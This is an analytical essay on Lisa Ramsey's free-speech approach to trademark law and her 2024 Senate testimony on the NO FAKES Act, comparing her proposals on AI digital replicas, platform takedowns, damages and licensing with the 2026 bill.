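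The defendant must first show that its use of the mark is informational or expressive. An informational use gives information about a product or refers to the trademark owner, as in a review, a comparative advertisement or an advertisement for repairs. An expressive use conveys an idea, a joke or an opinion. The judge asks how a reasonable person would understand the use and ignores the defendant's intent. "Nike" alone on a shoe label conveys only who made the shoe, so it doesn't qualify and the ordinary confusion test applies.

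If the defendant meets that requirement, the trademark owner can win only by proving one of two things:

1. The defendant's use is a false statement about its products, such as a false claim that the trademark owner sponsored or approved them.
2. The use is likely to mislead a reasonable person about the source of the goods, the services or the message.

On the second point, the judge considers the content and context of the use and the kind of product, but not consumer surveys or the usual list of confusion factors. It isn't enough that some people assume the owner gave permission. For example, in the "Michelob Oily" dispute, the survey respondents who thought the magazine needed the brewer's approval would no longer count against the magazine.

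Farley and Ramsey would allow a documentary to be called *UFO*. The title is informational because it describes the program's subject, unidentified flying objects. It makes no false claim about any magazine of the same name, and a reasonable viewer would think it described the program's subject rather than its producer. When UFO Magazine sued the television network Showtime, a federal court in Wyoming dismissed the case in 2022 under existing law. Farley and Ramsey want such early dismissals to be easier to get.

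A Halloween costume fails if it closely resembles Harry Potter's clothing and the package displays "Harry Potter" prominently. A famous name in the place where shoppers look for a brand is likely to make them think that the trademark owner produced the costume, though the seller can argue that the name is informational because it identifies the character. "Boy Wizard" would describe the costume without that risk. A brewer that falsely called its product the "official beer of the NFL" would lose on the first ground, no matter who buyers thought brewed it.

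Ramsey's blog post *The First Amendment Limits Trademark Rights, But How?* (2023), published two months before the Supreme Court ruled in *Jack Daniel's*, described uses that meet the threshold as presumptively fair. The ruling created a problem for that view, because she and Farley would protect even people who use another company's mark as part of their own brand. As a fallback for courts that want to follow *Jack Daniel's* closely, they proposed limiting the test to defendants who don't use the mark to show the source of their own products. Bad Spaniels would then lose the benefit of the test.

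### Linford's response

Jake Linford, a law professor at Florida State University, wrote an invited response for the American University Law Review's online forum. He called the article thorough and well defended, but predicted that courts wouldn't adopt its test after *Jack Daniel's*. He also expected *Vidal v. Elster* to make adoption less likely, and the Supreme Court later declined to apply heightened scrutiny in that case.

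Linford argues that the Constitution doesn't require the test either. The Supreme Court has never directly applied heightened First Amendment scrutiny to a dispute between a trademark owner and an alleged infringer. In its 1987 decision on the word "Olympic", it presumed that ordinary trademark law was constitutional. This is a fair account of the cases, but it shows only that the Court hasn't required such scrutiny, and Ramsey has argued since 2008 that it should.

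Linford's objection to the test's breadth is harder to answer. Trademarks are often expressive, even when companies use them as ordinary brand names, so a great many defendants could invoke the test. Linford warns that judges would then have to abandon or severely narrow rules that Congress wrote. The federal infringement statute expressly covers confusion about sponsorship and approval, but Farley and Ramsey would ignore such confusion unless the defendant had made a false statement.

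Farley and Ramsey anticipated some of this. They say the change wouldn't be disruptive, because their test would absorb defenses that courts already use and a defendant who misleads people about source would still lose. They also argue that judges may read "likely to cause confusion" narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, and point out that judges invented the multi-factor confusion test too. That is a reasonable defense of judges making doctrine, but it doesn't explain how a judge can disregard words in the statute. Congress could make the change without that difficulty, and Farley and Ramsey would prefer that.

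Their reply on breadth also has a drawback. If most defendants can meet the first requirement, the outcome will usually depend on whether the use misleads people about source. A judge would decide that by weighing content, context and product together, and the result may be no more predictable than under the test being replaced. The decision should at least be faster, since the judge could often make it from the complaint and a photograph of the product.

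The two sides also weigh shoppers' interests differently. Linford thinks existing doctrine helps courts balance the interests of owners, alleged infringers and the public. Farley and Ramsey concede that some fans want to know whether a band or a team licensed a shirt, but say others just want a funny shirt at a lower price. Under their test, fans who care would have to look for an express statement that the shirt is official. Linford and Ramsey debated whether the First Amendment should override trademark law at an event in Santa Clara in February 2024.

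### The 2026 book

In *Trademarks and Free Speech*, Ramsey (2026) covers ownership and enforcement in one framework for judging free speech challenges. In the chapter titles, she writes that registration laws "can chill" protected speech and that enforcement laws "suppress" it. This wording keeps some of the distinction she drew before *Tam* between refusing a registration and restricting speech.

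The concept of inherently valuable expression connects the two parts of the book. Ramsey encourages governments not to register such expression or grant broad rights in it. She also recommends that trademark statutes expressly allow certain informational, expressive and decorative fair uses of other people's marks. Someone selling shirts with a pun on them would then have a defense even if a trademark office had wrongly registered the pun. In 2023, she and Farley treated decorative use as arguably part of "expressive" use. If statutes listed it separately, sellers in Redbubble's position would have a clear statutory defense, and courts would not have to hear arguments about which doctrine applies.

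Ramsey addresses her reforms to legislatures, courts and trademark offices in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Her earlier articles suggest that legislatures would write the fair uses into law and let people challenge old registrations, trademark offices would refuse common phrases, and courts would interpret owners' rights narrowly and dismiss weak claims early. Relying on legislatures for the main change avoids Linford's objection that judges would be overriding the statute, but it doesn't answer his concern about shoppers who care whether a product is licensed.

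### Influence on courts and scholars

There is little evidence that courts have adopted Ramsey's proposals. The clearest official citation is Advocate General Bobek's, which Ramsey lists on her CV. The case concerned *Fack Ju Göhte*, the title of a German comedy film, which the EU's intellectual property office had refused to register on moral grounds. Bobek advised the Court of Justice to overturn the refusal, and in 2020 it did. He thought freedom of expression matters in trademark registration, but the article he cited had argued against a free speech right to register offensive marks, so the citation doesn't show that he accepted Ramsey's conclusion.

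Scholars have engaged with her work more closely, as Linford's response shows. Her 2003 proposal also drew notice outside law. *Prohibiting non-arbitrary trademarks* (2008), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that Ramsey had already made a serious case for something similar to abolishing such marks. The blogger had come close to suggesting abolition before finding her proposal.

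Trademark practice has moved furthest in her direction on failure to function, but she can't take much credit for starting the trend. The Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance on merely informational phrases in 2017, three years before her article. According to *Recommended Reading*, a notice from the Los Angeles Intellectual Property Law Association, a trademark blogger who recommended the article added that the appeal board had issued about half a dozen precedential decisions on the doctrine in the previous year.

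## From trademarks to AI digital replicas: the Senate testimony

In her written testimony on the NO FAKES Act, Ramsey cited two earlier works relevant to digital replicas. One was "Brandjacking on Social Networks", published in the Buffalo Law Review in 2010. "Brandjacking" gives examples of impersonation on Facebook and Twitter. Someone who opens an account in a company's name may not be selling anything, and the harm is that readers are mistaken about who is talking to them. Ramsey was concerned with how to balance the trademark owner's rights against free speech in such cases.

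The other was a brief on the right of publicity, a mostly state-law right to control certain uses of one's name, image, voice or likeness. It lets an actor sue a brewer that puts her face on a beer label without permission, even if no customer thinks she endorsed the beer. In 2015 Ramsey was one of 31 law professors who signed a brief supporting the video game company Electronic Arts in *Electronic Arts v. Davis*. Retired football players had sued the company under California law for using their likenesses in its Madden NFL games. The professors told the Supreme Court that lower courts were using at least five different tests to weigh the right of publicity against the First Amendment, which left creators unsure what they could say. The Court declined to hear the case.

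### The October 2023 draft

By April 2024, the senators had many worrying examples of AI digital replicas. The song "Heart on My Sleeve" had closely imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. A robocall had used a simulated Joe Biden to spread election disinformation, an advertisement for a dental plan had used a fake Tom Hanks, and teenagers had made fake nude images of their classmates.

The draft of the NO FAKES Act that circulated in the Senate in October 2023 would have dealt with such cases by giving every individual a new federal right to authorize digital replicas of their image, voice or visual likeness. Anyone who produced a replica without consent would have been liable, whatever they knew or intended. Someone who only published a replica or passed it on would have been liable if they knew it was unauthorized. A plaintiff could have claimed $5,000 per violation instead of proving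 a loss. The draft exempted news reports, documentaries, parody and several other uses, but labeling a replica as unauthorized would not have been a defense.

The draft also didn't require a plaintiff to show that the replica had fooled anyone. Ramsey's main objection was that this made it overbroad. She accepted that the government can ban fraud, misleading advertisements, obscenity and child pornography. But the draft also covered films, songs and political commentary that mislead nobody, and limits on such speech usually have to pass strict scrutiny. Ramsey thought the government's interest in preventing deceptive impersonation was arguably compelling, but the draft didn't require the replica to be deceptive, as a law written to serve that interest would.

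Her complaint about vagueness was mostly about a similar House bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, under which courts would balance the public's interest in access to a replica against the intellectual property interest in the voice or likeness. She said nobody could predict the result before a judge ruled, and people who couldn't afford to litigate would settle. She preferred the Senate draft's list of exceptions, but the draft didn't mention sexually explicit replicas, and she thought it gave no guidance on which of them it would ban.

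Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, whose members make biographical films and historical dramas, shared her concern about constitutional scrutiny. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA valued the breadth she criticized. The union has good reason to want a broad law, since actors can lose work to replicas even when audiences know they are replicas. Ramsey didn't dispute that, and she supported many of the draft's provisions. She thought a revised law could survive constitutional scrutiny if Congress treated lost work and deception as separate wrongs.

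The Supreme Court decided *Vidal v. Elster* about six weeks after the hearing. The Court's reliance on history helped the bill's supporters somewhat, but the case concerned only trademark registration, whereas the NO FAKES Act would make people liable for what they publish.

### Separate claims for separate harms

Ramsey proposed that Congress split the bill into several claims, each with its own requirements and defenses. She modeled this on the federal trademark statute, which treats infringement and dilution as separate claims and requires likely confusion only for infringement.

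The first claim would cover deceptive impersonation in political messages as well as advertisements. Ramsey cited a case in which a federal appeals court applied infringement law to a political group that used a rival's name, "United We Stand America", for its own messages. The Supreme Court had cited that case with approval in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), four Justices refused to treat false statements as a category outside the First Amendment, so Ramsey suggested that the law would be constitutionally safer if it applied when people believed a recording was authentic and relied on it to their detriment. That requirement would bring the claim close to ordinary fraud. It might also exclude a fake recording that only embarrasses a senator, because the listeners who believe it may not be harmed themselves.

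Another claim could cover sexually explicit deepfakes without requiring proof that anyone believed they were real. The main precedent against such a law is *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a ban on simulated child pornography that involved no real children. Ramsey argued that deepfakes differ because they show an identifiable person, who suffers humiliation and distress when the image looks just like her. This distinction is convincing because the Court's reasoning depended on there being no victim.

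A further claim could protect performers from replicas that replace them. Ramsey relied on *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), in which a television station broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the station from his claim. Ramsey inferred that a ban on replicas that substitute for a living performer would likely be constitutional too. She thought the right should end when the performer dies, because the dead can't lose work.

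That inference goes further than the case. The station showed an act Zacchini had performed, whereas an AI song in Drake's voice may not copy any performance he gave. Ramsey acknowledged that some commentators would limit *Zacchini* to cases where someone takes an entire act. Still, her version of the claim is narrow, since it would not restrict Elvis impersonators, cover bands or biographical films such as *Bob Marley: One Love*, which she said depict performers without replacing them.

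Ramsey was least confident about a general federal right to control and be paid for every use of one's identity. She advised Congress to limit such a right to advertising and commercial products, or to exempt noncommercial uses.

Disclaimers show why one rule can't serve all these claims. Suppose someone posts a fake video of a senator with a prominent label reading "AI imitation". If the legal wrong is deception, the label may remove it, because viewers know the senator isn't speaking. If the video is pornographic, the label doesn't reduce the harm to the person depicted. A label also does little to help an actor whose studio has replaced her with a replica. Ramsey thought the draft's rule that disclaimers never excuse liability made sense for sexual material but might restrict too much speech in a law against impersonation.

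Her use of trademark law as a model is a little awkward, since she considers most of dilution law unconstitutional. Three weeks after the hearing, in *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey* (2024), she wrote that right of publicity laws resemble dilution law more than infringement law when a use isn't deceptive. She explains in a footnote to her testimony that the two have different goals, requirements and defenses. That explanation is convincing for sexual deepfakes and for performers, because people, unlike brands, can be humiliated or lose their livelihoods. It is less convincing for a general right to be paid for the use of one's face, which, like dilution law, protects the commercial value of a sign even when nobody is misled.

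### Exceptions, platforms and damages

Ramsey also wanted clearer exceptions, so that judges could dismiss weak claims early and platforms could recognize bad complaints. She asked for an exception for teaching and an open-ended defense modeled on fair use in copyright. But she thought the parody exception shouldn't protect a "parody" that would mislead a reasonable person about who is speaking. She supported the exception for news, but said it might allow a replica of the late Walter Cronkite to read the news, which she doubted Congress intended.

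She recommended giving platforms a safe harbor like the one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields a service from liability for users' uploads if it removes infringing material after receiving a notice. Without one, a platform would probably take down anything that drew a complaint. Senator Thom Tillis, the subcommittee's ranking member, asked her in writing whether the bill needed such a system, and her answer was much more detailed than her testimony.

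Ramsey argued that nobody should be liable without actual and specific knowledge that a particular recording or image contained an unauthorized replica. It wouldn't be enough for a platform to know that some of its users were making deepfakes. She reasoned that a platform can't tell by listening whether a voice belongs to someone who happens to sound like the singer, or whether the singer approved a replica. FKA twigs, for example, makes authorized replicas of herself. Ramsey also opposed holding companies liable for AI tools that have lawful uses, unless they intentionally encouraged users to break the law.

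Takedown systems can suppress lawful speech too, since a platform risks much less by removing a video than by keeping it up. Ramsey therefore wanted the law to let users file counter-notices and let platforms restore material immediately if a complaint was abusive or frivolous. She also pointed out that no government register shows who owns the rights in a voice, a problem that copyright and trademark owners don't have to the same degree. A platform could ask complainants for a passport, but that would raise privacy concerns, and the passport might be fake.

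She also noted that the draft set damages at $5,000 per violation but didn't define a "violation". Her example was a teenager who makes a sexually explicit deepfake of a classmate and posts it, and it spreads as friends repost it. If one replica is one violation, he owes $5,000. If making it and publishing it count separately, he owes $10,000. If making it counts as one violation and each of 1,000 posts and reposts counts as another, he owes $5,005,000. Counting views would raise the total further. Without a definition, anyone who sends a threatening letter can claim that very large damages are at stake.

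### Who should own a person's replica

Finally, Ramsey proposed that federal law replace similar state laws and that Congress limit what people can sign away. She argued that a single national rule would make it cheaper to find out what the law allows, and that one restrictive state could otherwise lead a platform to remove material that is legal everywhere else. The argument about cost is sensible, but uniformity protects speech only if the federal law is narrow, because an overbroad one would chill speech in every state, including those that now have no such law.

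The witnesses disagreed most directly about the transfer of replica rights. Robert Kyncl, chief executive of Warner Music Group, wanted artists to be able to transfer their rights fully, while Crabtree-Ireland wanted time limits. Ramsey was wary of any transfer, because a company that owned a singer's replica could make it say things the singer never would, and listeners would have no way of knowing. She mentioned "Joan Is Awful", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a woman's life becomes a streaming show because she accepted the terms and conditions.

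Artists could sell fully transferable rights for a larger sum up front, but Ramsey worried that new performers have little bargaining power and would have to accept whatever terms they were offered. For the same reason, she doubted that requiring a lawyer or union membership, as Tillis had suggested in a question, would be enough. She wanted every license to be in writing, separately negotiated and tied to a specific use, such as one album or film series. For children and inexperienced performers, she suggested a right to revoke a license after a period such as a year.

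### The 2026 bill

Members of Congress introduced versions of the bill in 2024 and 2025 that did not pass, then introduced a fourth version on May 20, 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, according to Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026). The table compares Ramsey's requests with the committee's text of S. 4591, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

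| Ramsey's request in 2024 | The committee's text in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specific exceptions, including teaching and an open-ended fair use defense | Mostly: exceptions for news, biography, commentary and parody, and for nonprofit libraries and schools, but no general fair use defense |
| Safe harbor for platforms that act on notices | Yes |
| Counter-notices and quick restoration | Partly: users may file counter-notices, but platforms choose whether to restore material and must wait at least 14 days |
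| Actual and specific knowledge | Mostly: platforms need a notice or court order about the material, and others need actual knowledge; willful avoidance also counts |
| Separate claims for separate harms | No: one claim covers deceptive, sexual and substitute replicas |
| Disclaimers as a possible answer to an impersonation claim | No: disclaimers are never a defense |
| A clear unit for damages | Yes for individuals: $5,000 per work |
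| Preemption of state laws | Partly: many existing state claims survive |
| Limits on transfers and licenses | Yes: no transfer of ownership during life, and licenses of up to 10 years that describe the intended uses |

A match doesn't show that Ramsey caused the change, because Tillis had already asked about takedown notices, preemption and safeguards for licenses, and Crabtree-Ireland had also asked for time limits.

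Making a replica no longer creates liability by itself, which is an important improvement. The bill covers making a replica available to the public, so someone who generates a celebrity's voice at home and plays it for no one else is not liable. Companies that offer AI tools are liable only if a tool is primarily designed to copy specific people without authorization, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that purpose. This is close to what Ramsey recommended for tools with lawful uses.

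The new damages rule also answers most of her question. The teenager whose video appears 1,000 times would owe $5,000 for the one work, unless the classmate proved greater losses, and a court could add punitive damages for malice. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to a limit of $750,000 per work, which it would reach at 150 copies or displays.

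Other changes are less favorable to speech. The 2023 draft covered only replicas "nearly indistinguishable" from the real person, though the senators had left those words in brackets. The 2026 bill covers any "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as the person, so it might cover an imitation that careful listeners could tell from the original.

The 2026 revisions added the counter-notice process, which Representative Salazar's office describes as a way to better protect free speech. It is much harder to use than the complaint process. A complainant can sign electronically, but a user who wants a video restored must sign on paper in front of a notary. If the video is a parody of a candidate and the complaint comes ten days before an election, the minimum wait of 14 days will keep the video down until after the vote. The bill imposes a $25,000 penalty for knowingly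 false complaints, which Ramsey would probably welcome, but the same penalty applies to counter-notices. That is five times what an individual owes for posting an unlawful replica, so a cautious user may decide not to contest a takedown.

The bill would not preempt claims about digital replicas under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, or state laws on sexual and election-related replicas. Much of the variation in state law that Ramsey complained about in 2024 would therefore remain alongside the federal law.

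Her basic objection still applies, because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove deception. But the committee's text treats some harms differently. Sexually explicit replicas lose the exceptions for news, biography and parody, which is roughly what she had suggested. A documentary or biographical film loses its exception if the replica creates the false impression that the footage is authentic. The exception for parody and satire, however, applies only to "bona fide" uses "consistent with the public interest", and courts would have to work out what those words mean. She criticized the House bill for the same kind of uncertainty, though on a larger scale.

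Trendacosta (2026) went further in *Tell Congress*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether it might apply to satire from sites such as The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares.

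Blackburn replied that the bill was a tool against online scams and did not threaten free speech. If scams were the only target, the bill could require proof that a replica deceived someone, and Ramsey's first claim would be enough. But its sponsors also want to protect performers and give every American a property right in their voice and likeness, and those aims are harder to reconcile with the First Amendment. Cruz's objection blocked only the expedited route, so the Senate could still pass the bill by an ordinary vote, but it had not become law as of early December 2026.
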